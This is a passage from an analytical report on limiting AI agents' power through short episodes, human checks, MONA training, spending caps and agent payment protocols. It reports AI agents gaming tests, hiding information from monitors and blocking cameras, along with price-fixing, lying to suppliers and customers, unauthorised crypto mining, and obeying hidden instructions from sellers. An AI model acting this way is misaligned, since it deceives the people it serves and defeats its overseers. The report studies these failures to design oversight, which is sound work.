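Short episodes still make such a plan harder, because every step has to get past a check. If a theft took ten episodes and each check had an independent 20% chance of exposing it, the theft would go unnoticed about 11% of the time (0.8^10). It would be more likely to succeed if each step looked harmless by itself, for example if the agent opened an account in one episode and raised its transfer limit in another. The engineer would then have to look for patterns across episodes as well as check each one. Deleting the agent's notes makes coordination harder, but the work she approves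 also carries information forward. Copies of the same model might not need notes if each could predict what the others would do.

A developer could instead try to give the system short-term aims. Carlsmith thinks these would weaken its incentives to seek power, partly because it would have less time to do so. A system with a long-term aim may also make sacrifices now for later gains, for example by behaving well for months so that its developer will deploy it. A system that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from waiting. It is also more likely to give up extra computers or money once it has finished its task, because it has no later use for them.

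Carlsmith has two doubts about relying on this. One is the demand, described earlier, for AI systems that pursue long-term aims.

He also questions whether developers can produce short-term aims at all. Training selects systems that perform well, and different aims can lead to the same good performance. In his example, if a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, a system may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. Training on tasks with many sequential steps seems especially likely to produce systems that plan across the whole sequence. Still, Carlsmith notes that short-sightedness is a fairly coarse property, so developers may find it easier to produce and test for than more precise aims.

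### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward a system for its final result or for each step. Rewarding each step, known as process supervision, lets them reward sound reasoning rather than lucky guesses. But ordinary training also credits each step with the rewards that follow it, so the system can still learn to take a step that earns little by itself if it leads to a large reward later.

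Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed this connection. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i* and *n* is the last step, ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the step that leads, on average, to the highest value of

*r*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *r*ₙ

Under MONA, the system learns to maximise only

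*r*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn to carry out long plans, but training favours plans whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. A system hacks its reward when it scores well in a way that its designers would object to if they understood it. They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments:

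- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned rewards for correct tests and for code that passed them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate, more thorough tests.
- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or refused the loan using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to describe identical finances more doubtfully for some nationalities and to base its decision on the tone. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed this. Under MONA, the model scored about as well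 as it could without using nationality.
- **Pushing boxes.** A simple program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. The ordinary program learned to block the camera's view so that it could score with two boxes, while the MONA program pushed in one.

In the code and loan tasks, MONA lowered the reward during training, but this was no real loss because the missing reward would have come from cheating. However, MONA also discourages good ideas that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues cite an AlphaGo move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They think a system trained with MONA would find it difficult, if not impossible, to learn such a move. MONA could therefore reduce usefulness most in the kind of research that Amodei hopes for, where AI is valuable because it has ideas that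 experts miss.

Basing approval on results could save the overseer's time, but it can also bring back the behavior that approval was meant to prevent. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the final decision and used its score as the approval for the rewritten application. The model soon learned again to hide the applicant's nationality in the application, because the hidden message still improved the score. Work passed between episodes can therefore carry information that the designers meant to remove, even when it appears to contain only what the next step needs.

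MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which the system could do unacceptable harm. Nobody knows how small that is for a system far more capable than people. Their evidence comes from simple settings. The language-model tasks had two steps each, and the researchers told the coding model it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it causes a catastrophe.

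### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes dividing a task into the smallest pieces possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Leading language models that worked through the whole puzzle in one go could usually manage five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

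Their system, MAKER, made separate calls to a small language model for every move. Each call supplied the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position it would produce. MAKER repeated the call until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from reasoning that had gone wrong. It solved the puzzle without a mistake.

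Voting works because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose each answer is right with probability *p* and only one wrong answer competes with it. The chance that the right answer is the first to get *k* votes ahead is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured, a system without voting would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million moves. Requiring a three-vote lead would give it a 99.9% chance of getting every move right. If the error rate rose to 1 in 100, that chance would fall to 34%, but requiring a four-vote lead would raise it to about 99%.

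The puzzle divides far more cleanly than most work. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the positions of the disks record everything the next call needs. Each move has one right answer, so a program can count the votes by looking for exact matches. The engineer with the database, however, has to decide how to divide the work herself. Two good scripts may look completely different, and an early decision about how to store addresses may cause a problem ten pieces later. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested how well models carry out a plan, not whether they have the insight to devise one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a version that also divides up the problem. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

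They also expect safety benefits, since a model that handles one tiny step can see and affect little of the world. Small models, which are less likely to be dangerous, can do most of the work. But voting protects mainly against errors that differ from one call to the next. If copies of a model shared an unwanted aim, they might all vote for the same harmful step. A firm worried about power-seeking would need different models to vote, or people to check the work.

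### What the checks cost

The cost of human checks depends on how often the agent fails. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate this. He found that METR's data roughly fitted the assumption that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with the task measured by how long a person would take. An agent's chance of success then declines like a radioactive substance:

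success = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *T* is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. The model explains why an agent that can do one day's work may not be able to do two. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

For an agent with a half-life of four hours, the 16-hour database job is four half-lives long, so it would succeed about 6% of the time. If the engineer splits the job into 16 one-hour pieces, the agent has an 84% chance of completing each. If she catches every failure and has the agent retry each piece until it succeeds, she can expect about 19 attempts, which take 3.2 hours to check at 10 minutes each. This saves her nearly 13 hours of work.

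Shorter pieces fail less often but need more checks. If she splits the job into 192 five-minute pieces, she can expect about 195 attempts. Even at 3 minutes each, the checks take her 9.7 hours. The table's figures for other lengths are based on a check time of 2.4 minutes plus 7.6 minutes for every hour of work in the piece, which comes to 3 minutes for a five-minute piece and 10 minutes for a one-hour piece.

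| Length of each piece | Number of pieces | Chance of success per attempt | Expected attempts | Time per check | Total checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 192 | 98.6% | 195 | 3 minutes | 9.7 hours |
| 15 minutes | 64 | 96% | 67 | 4 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 1 hour | 16 | 84% | 19 | 10 minutes | 3.2 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 | 50% | 8 | 33 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6% | 16 | 124 minutes | 33 hours |

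The total is lowest when each piece lasts about 70 minutes, and it changes little between 30 minutes and two hours. An engineer who wanted to give the agent less unsupervised time could therefore shorten the pieces from an hour to 30 minutes, which would add less than half an hour of checking. Shortening them to five minutes would add more than six hours.

The result depends heavily on how long each check takes her. With one-hour pieces, 5-minute checks would bring the total down to 1.6 hours, while 30-minute checks would raise it to 9.5. If each check took more than about 50 minutes, she would save time by doing the whole job herself.

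The share of errors she misses matters just as much. If she overlooks 10% of failed pieces, the chance that all 16 approved pieces are right falls from 100% to 74%, and if she overlooks 30%, it falls to 41%. Five-minute pieces barely help if she still overlooks the same share. At a 10% miss rate, they raise the chance only to 76%. Smaller pieces improve the result if they make errors easier to spot, but worsen it if she gets bored and stops reading carefully.

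### How far the assumptions hold

The half-life model is only approximate. It predicts that an agent's 80% time horizon will be about a third of its 50% horizon, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested 36 combinations of models and tasks and found that a steady proportional decline fitted best in 28. In the others, strong models remained almost perfect up to a critical length and then got much worse. A firm that knew this length could end each episode just before reaching it.

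*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Ord no longer thinks the failure rate is constant, and now thinks an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao argues that time-horizon curves can't show this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the risk of failure stays constant within each task. Most of the successes on long tasks will come from the easy ones, so the combined success rate will fall more slowly than it would if all the tasks had the same constant risk. The curve will look as if the risk declines during each task, even though it stays constant.

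Zhao instead measured how often two runs of the same task both succeeded. For five leading models in an older release of METR's data, the results counted against a constant or falling risk. That conclusion relies on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in a newer release it depends on how METR obtained the human times.

This uncertainty affects the benefit of splitting more than the time spent checking. The half-life formula can be changed to 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*) to allow for a changing risk, where *k* is below 1 if the risk falls over time and above 1 if it rises. If *k* is 0.6, the agent completes the whole database job 20% of the time, and the engineer spends 3.6 hours checking one-hour pieces. If *k* is 1.5, these figures fall to 0.4% and 2.9 hours.

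The assumption that retries are independent matters more. Zhao notes that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails at something once is therefore likely to fail at it again. In the extreme case, the agent could always do 84% of the pieces and never do the rest. Even if the engineer took over after the first failure, she would do about two and a half pieces herself, and her total time would rise from 3.2 hours to about 5.2.

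Ord also points out that people's success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict, possibly because people are better than AI agents at correcting their earlier mistakes. If so, the engineer's checks provide error correction that an agent working alone lacks, and they will become less valuable as agents improve at catching their own errors.

### Whether people check the work

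The engineer in the example reads everything. Software teams give some idea of what happens in practice, because developers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues can review before adding them to the main program.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that set its developers a public target of doubling their output with AI. Their rate of pull requests doubled after about nine months of using it. At the level of use in April 2026, pull requests per developer were 1.8 times their earlier level, and the number of lines changed was about 2.2 times its earlier level. If reviewers had no more time than before, they could give each line less than half as much attention.

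The public records of open-source projects show that many changes made by or with AI get no visible review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agents' pull requests to popular projects had no recorded review, and that agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people made with AI help had received no review or comment from anyone except the contributor. These figures probably overstate the lack of oversight, because somebody may have read a change without leaving a comment.

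The evidence from AI developers is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor. Contributors whom the study classed as operators of agent fleets already had less review than others before agents came into use, at about 50%. Their rate then fell below 30%, or to 40% if the comparison follows the same active projects throughout.

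More frequent checks can also make people less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely they examined an agent's requests depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that constant requests defeat the purpose of an agent. They studied 205 people's decisions about sharing personal data and built a program that predicted those decisions with 85% accuracy. Such a program could spare users many interruptions, but it would get about one decision in seven wrong, and the study didn't cover actions such as deleting files or making payments.

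Yan tested whether people could avoid repeated approval by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on an AI reviewer, and a third wrote rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask first.

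The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time, counting the time spent writing them. They also blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than approving each action did. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133 themselves.

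Yan's figures imply that people who had to approve every action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. If the engineer overlooked the same share of failed pieces, the chance that all 16 approved pieces were right would be about 31%. That is probably too low for her, because she knows her database better than the participants knew the simulated agent. It may be realistic for a customer who can't judge the work he hires an agent to do.

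The timing of checks may also matter. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. A reviewer has something to assess after a meaningful piece of work, but may have almost nothing to assess when an agent asks to run a single command.

### The tasks that lose the most

Splitting works best when the task already has natural breaks and a reliable test at each one. In the drug company's laboratory, technicians measured every batch of molecules before the system proposed another, so stopping there added little delay.

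Splitting a task reduces an AI system's usefulness much more when errors appear only at the end. Every script for the new database might pass its own test, but customers might still be unable to log in because two scripts treat email addresses differently. If half of all failures stay hidden until the end, the finished job will work only about 24% of the time. The engineer would need to run the whole process about four times on average, with 12 hours of checking, unless the final test showed her which piece to fix. Agents also do worse on this kind of work. METR's researchers observed that they struggled in environments without clear feedback, where a person also finds it hardest to judge a single piece.

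Splitting also takes more of the engineer's time when the plan changes midway. The arithmetic so far leaves out the time she needs to write instructions for each piece. If this takes 15 minutes, 16 pieces add four hours to her 3.2 hours of checking. Suppose she discovers halfway through that the old database contains duplicate customers, which makes the first eight pieces useless and the other eight sets of instructions wrong. Rewriting all 16 sets of instructions takes another four hours, and checking the repeated work takes about 1.6. Her total is almost 13 hours, so using the agent has saved her little time. An agent working on the whole job without stopping might have noticed the duplicates and adjusted its own plan.

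The engineer could ask one agent to manage the plan while other agents did the pieces in short sessions. This would save her much of the writing, but the planning agent would work for the whole project, remember what had happened and decide what the other agents saw. She could limit the danger by giving it no passwords and reading the plan whenever it changed. If the plan changed every hour, though, she would again spend all day reading.

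## Giving agents money, accounts and the power to pay

An agent can plan a project without any passwords, but eventually someone has to pay for what the project needs. If the engineer's planning agent decides that the new database needs a bigger server, she can rent one herself or let the agent do it.

Money differs from most permissions, such as permission to edit a file, because an agent can exchange it for other things. An agent with $500 could rent computers, hire a freelancer or buy access to somebody's data, and its owner can't easily list in advance everything it might buy.

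An account also gives an agent a lasting identity. The engineer closed each session after an hour and let its passwords expire, but a bank or shop account would keep its balance, purchase history and good standing with sellers. A later session could then use whatever an earlier one had left there.

### Six financial permissions

An owner can give an agent financial power in steps. The table assumes that the sums involved stay about the same.

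| The agent may | What the owner gains | What opportunity it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a purchase | Less time spent searching | Steering the owner's money towards a particular seller |
| Fill a basket for approval | Less time spent ordering | Slipping in items that the owner approves without noticing |
| Spend under a cap | Purchases while the owner is busy or asleep | Buying computing power, labour or access, up to the cap |
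| Hold a balance | Paying several suppliers and planning ahead | Saving up for something larger than a daily cap would allow |
| Earn and reinvest | A business that can grow without new funding | Having more money than the owner ever provided |
| Open new accounts | New suppliers, markets and currencies | Escaping limits on the old accounts, and keeping funds the owner can't find |

A daily spending cap limits an agent less if the agent can keep what it doesn't spend. An agent that can spend $50 a day and loses whatever it doesn't use can never make a $1,000 purchase. If it can keep the unspent money, it can make that purchase by saving for 20 days. If it can also reinvest its earnings, the original sum no longer limits how much it can spend.

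An agent that only recommends suppliers to a large manufacturer can influence far more money than one that buys office snacks, and an agent that can sign contracts can owe more than it holds. When the testing company Andon Labs opened a shop for an agent to run, it gave the agent $100,000, but the three-year lease cost $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all. People, rather than the agent, signed that lease, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026).

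### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a user wants a coffee grinder for no more than $120 and is about to board a long flight. Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025 to make such purchases safer. With AP2 and an ordinary card, hers might go like this:

1. She tells the agent what she wants. It drafts a payment mandate, which records what it may buy, for how much and until when. She checks the mandate and signs it on her phone. It expires on Friday.
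2. The agent finds a suitable grinder for $105, plus $9 for delivery. The shop signs the basket, which commits it to that item at that price.
3. The agent presents her mandate. The shop and the company that holds her card details check that the basket matches it and that it hasn't expired.
4. The card company issues a restricted credential, a substitute for her card number that works only at this shop, for this amount and for a short time. A thief who copied it could do little with it.
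5. Her bank checks her balance and any daily cap. If she had capped the agent at $150 a day and it had already spent $50, the bank would refuse the payment.
6. The bank approves the payment, the shop ships the grinder, and the money reaches the shop's account, often a day or more later. Each side keeps a receipt.
7. If the grinder never arrives, she asks for a refund. The mandates and receipts are evidence of what she agreed to.

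If she were at home, she could approve the finished basket instead. Vellum's *Google's AP2* explains that the shop would still sign first, and she would then sign the basket and the payment together by approving them.

These checks confirm that a purchase fits her instructions, but not that it is a good one. An agent that paid $119 for a terrible grinder would pass all of them, and one that believed a dishonest shop's description might too. The cap and the expiry date limit how much she can lose, and the refund right determines how much of that she can get back.

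### The main payment schemes

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two linked mandates, one for the checkout and one for the payment. Each has an open form, which sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, and a closed form for a particular purchase. The launch version had three mandates, for the user's intent, the basket and the payment. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its passwordless sign-in standards, where development will continue.

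AP2 doesn't move money, so it can work alongside other schemes. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe created the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside chatbots. Visa and Mastercard have programmes that let agents use their card networks. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025. It lets a website reply to an agent's request with a price, which the agent's wallet then pays in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to match the value of a currency such as the dollar.

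| Scheme | How it limits the agent | After a bad payment |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed mandates for the item, price and time | Depends on the payment method, with the mandates as evidence |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | A payment token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry time | Usual card disputes |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay | A substitute card number tied to the agent, with limits the user sets | Usual card disputes |
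| x402 | The wallet's balance and any rules its owner adds | No card-style dispute, so a refund depends on the seller |

Companies have publicised their partners more than their sales. Google announced AP2 with more than 60 supporting firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and Coinbase, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. That shows interest in the standard, but firms can support a protocol without processing any payments.

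OpenAI had the best opportunity to test whether people wanted to buy through an AI system. *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout to a service with more than 700 million weekly users. Americans could buy from Etsy sellers immediately, and more than a million Shopify merchants were to follow. *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*, by the market research firm Forrester, reports that OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March 2026, just over five months after the launch, and attributes the closure to weak performance. ChatGPT now focuses on helping people find products, and most merchants with apps inside it appear to send customers to their own sites to pay. American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments* argues that OpenAI is only moving purchases to third parties.

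Either way, OpenAI kept product search and dropped payment. This fits the view that much of an AI system's value lies in its suggestions. It is weak evidence about more independent agents, though, because Instant Checkout asked users to confirm each purchase. It saved them a few clicks, whereas a more independent agent could buy the grinder without them, for example while they were on a flight.

### Who bears the loss

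In the US, how much a user can lose depends largely on whether she authorised the payment. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. For a lost or stolen debit card, the limit is $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of finding out, and generally $500 if she takes longer. She can lose more if she ignores her statements for over 60 days. But if she gave someone else the card or its code, the bank can generally treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells it they no longer are.

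Regulators wrote these rules for people, and how they apply to software is unsettled. If a court treated an agent like a friend who had borrowed the user's card, the user would have to pay for its foolish purchases. She would have a better case if the agent had exceeded the limits of a signed mandate. A mandate can therefore help either side in a dispute, because it can prove that the agent exceeded its limits or that the user agreed to the purchase.

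The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires banks to refund unauthorised payments quickly, normally by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 if a thief used her card, and the whole loss if she was grossly negligent. She must usually confirm online payments with two kinds of proof, such as her phone and her fingerprint. The confirmation has to be linked to a specific amount and payee, which an agent shopping overnight may not know in advance. Exemptions cover some small payments and some payments that the seller initiates under an earlier agreement. If that agreement left the amount open and the seller took more than she could reasonably have expected, she can claim a refund within eight weeks.

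EU consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so they can undo many of an agent's mistakes. US federal law gives no such general right. Businesses get less protection in both places, so the engineer's company would depend more on its contracts with the bank and the agent's supplier.

### Losses from incompetence

Anthropic and Andon Labs have tested how well agents handle money by giving them small businesses to run. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs supplied the goods and restocked the fridge.

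The shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Anthropic thought better tools and instructions could fix many of these problems.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent records of its customers and costs. It withheld any means of paying suppliers, so that a person would check each purchase. The business still improved under this basket-for-approval arrangement, until few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic found that requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before making an offer was among the most useful changes. Because so much changed at once, the trial doesn't show how much money the checks on purchases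 cost or saved.

Andon Labs then gave agents more freedom. In San Francisco, it gave $100,000 and a corporate card to an agent called Luna, which ran on a Claude model, and told it to run a shop and manage the employees. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders wanted to learn where such agents fail. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close. It had also offered an employee an advance through a payment account it didn't have.

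An agent called Mona, at first using Google's Gemini, ran a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May 2026, about a month after the café opened, Mona had spent over $16,000 and made $5,700 in sales. It had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that it also ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they dropped out of the text the model could take in at one time.

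Andon Labs' slides on AI Engineer (2026) show that it dropped Gemini after the café had lost nearly $6,000 before fixed costs. The café was still struggling in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that running the AI often cost as much as the day's sales or more.

These results count against the idea that today's agents become more useful as soon as their owners let them run a business. But Andon Labs had no similar human-run shop to compare them with, and new shops and cafés often lose money. Rent alone would have come to $30,000 over Luna's four months. The agents also had help. Andon Labs formally employed the staff and guaranteed their pay. People still did the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

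### Losses from manipulation

An agent that can refuse a bad deal when left alone may still accept one under pressure. Anthropic's employees talked the first shopkeeper into giving them discount codes and free goods, including a metal cube. It announced that it would abolish the codes, then brought them back within days. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters tried a later version in their newsroom and persuaded it to give away its whole stock. That version also bought a PlayStation and a live fish, according to Retail Customer Experience.

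Anthropic had tried to prevent this by appointing a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

Microsoft researchers tested manipulation on a larger scale in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market they released in November 2025. In their experiments, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents offering restaurant meals and home improvements. Some businesses invented awards or hid instructions in their messages. A few models resisted most of these tricks, but hidden instructions led others, including GPT-4o, to send all their payments to dishonest sellers. Even when no business cheated, customer agents tended to accept the first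 offer they received, and replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

No real money was at stake, and newer models may do better. In a live business, though, people can keep looking for new tricks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that people usually tried several times a day to fool each of its agents. Most of them were curious staff at technology companies. Thieves would have a stronger incentive, especially if one trick worked on every copy of an agent.

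### Agents that took more than anyone intended

The real shops have produced little evidence of agents seeking power, which is a different problem from poor judgement or gullibility. The nearest case in Project Vend came after an employee reported thefts from the fridge. The agent tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone and the offer was below California's minimum wage. It was apparently making a clumsy attempt to protect the shop, and it backed down when another employee objected.

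Simulations provide clearer cases. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, created by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year and deals with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 in early 2026. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182 in July, or about 22 times its starting money. An owner who lends an agent $500 therefore can't assume that its influence will stay limited to $500 worth.

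Some of the agents made their money dishonestly. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and misled customers about refunds. A later model, Claude Fable 5, planned to turn a competitor into a customer who depended on it for stock. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning about "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

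This is unintended power-seeking in roughly Carlsmith's sense, since the agent was trying to control a rival to make money. However, the test encouraged this behaviour. BusinessDay reports that Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects that the customers aren't real. But a real owner might give much the same instruction without meaning to authorise a cartel.

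It is also unclear whether good conduct costs an agent much profit. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than earlier Claude models and gave up their other abuses, but it earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* points to another possible explanation for the lower earnings. At its highest setting, the model reasoned at much greater length and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, so it may have remembered less. Opus 5 then set its record while inventing rival bids to show suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Andon Labs could make a more useful comparison by running the same model with and without a strict ban on cheating.

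In the clearest real case, a research team linked to Alibaba reported that its agent ROME, while being trained, used some of the computing power meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. The team learned of this through network security alerts. A company that withholds money from an agent therefore also has to watch for other resources the agent could turn into money.

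### Why small caps can add up

A company that sells a shopping agent might cap each customer's copy at $50 a day, which the customer may find reassuring. But if 1,000 customers use the agent, its copies can together spend $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million in a month.

The danger depends on whether the copies fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of wasting its full $50 on any given day. If they fail independently, about 10 will fail each day, at an average cost of $500, and the total will exceed $1,000 on fewer than one day in 600. If they all fail together, the average cost is still $500 a day, but it comes as a loss of $50,000 about once every 100 days.

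Copies of one model can fail together for several reasons. They may receive the same faulty update or read the same deceptive web page, and if they share an unwanted aim, they may all act on it when the same opportunity appears. After the first shop trial, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models could go wrong for similar reasons and cause wider effects.

The company could also cap the combined daily spending of all customers. If each customer normally spends $5 a day, a shared limit of $8,000 would leave room for ordinary variation and reduce the most that could be spent in a day from $50,000 to $8,000. It would also block honest purchases on the busiest shopping days. The company would have to enforce the limit across every customer's bank and card, because each bank would see only a few ordinary $50 payments.

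### What approval costs

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which 69 of the company's employees each gave an agent a $100 budget and told it what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then negotiated and agreed deals with one another without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard he already owned. Of the employees who answered the question, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

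If both sides had needed to approve each deal, the employees would have made 372 decisions, or about five each. That is a modest burden, and a quick check would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. The agents could still have done all the searching and negotiating. The employees would have lost some deals while away from their desks, but probably not many, since they all worked in one office.

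Approval would have helped less against bad prices. Anthropic also ran the market with a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, representing some of the employees. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same items for $2.68 more on average and bought them for $2.45 less, substantial differences given the median price of $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so they would presumably have approved the worse ones too.

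Requiring the user to approve every payment reduces an agent's usefulness most when payments are small and frequent. An agent doing research might use x402 to buy 1,000 web pages at a cent each. The pages would cost $10, but approving them at five seconds each would take the user 83 minutes, and she would probably stop reading the requests long before the end. If she approves a $10 budget instead, she can't lose more than $10, as long as the agent can't earn more money or open another account.

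## Keeping AI out of decisions where errors are grave

A budget can limit how much money a user loses, but not the harm from a wrong prescription or a missile launched by mistake. People often keep AI out of decisions like these, or require a person to take part.

### Four degrees of exclusion

A hospital that wants help with prescriptions could exclude AI to different degrees.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What a doctor does | What the hospital gives up |
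|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nothing | Makes the whole decision | Any help AI could give |
| Advice only | Recommends a drug and dose | Decides, then writes the prescription | Time spent deciding and writing |
| Action after authorisation | Prepares the prescription and sends it once approved | Approves or refuses each one | Time spent waiting for approval |
| Action within a tested range | Issues routine prescriptions and refers the rest | Handles referrals and checks a sample | Help with cases outside the range |

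Safin and Balta distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop and call a person, for example when its information is contradictory. Authorisation is a checkpoint, while action within a tested range relies heavily on escalation. Escalation saves time on easy cases, but a system that is wrong and has high confidence in its answer won't call a person.

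### Grave decisions and opportunities for power

Keeping AI out of grave decisions reduces the harm from its mistakes, but may do little to stop it from gaining power. A system that reads chest scans for tumours could cause a patient's death with a wrong answer, yet no answer would bring it money, passwords or extra computers. An agent that resets passwords and installs updates for a hospital's office staff would, on most days, waste an hour of someone's time at worst, but it might have an administrator account that gives it access to every computer in the building.

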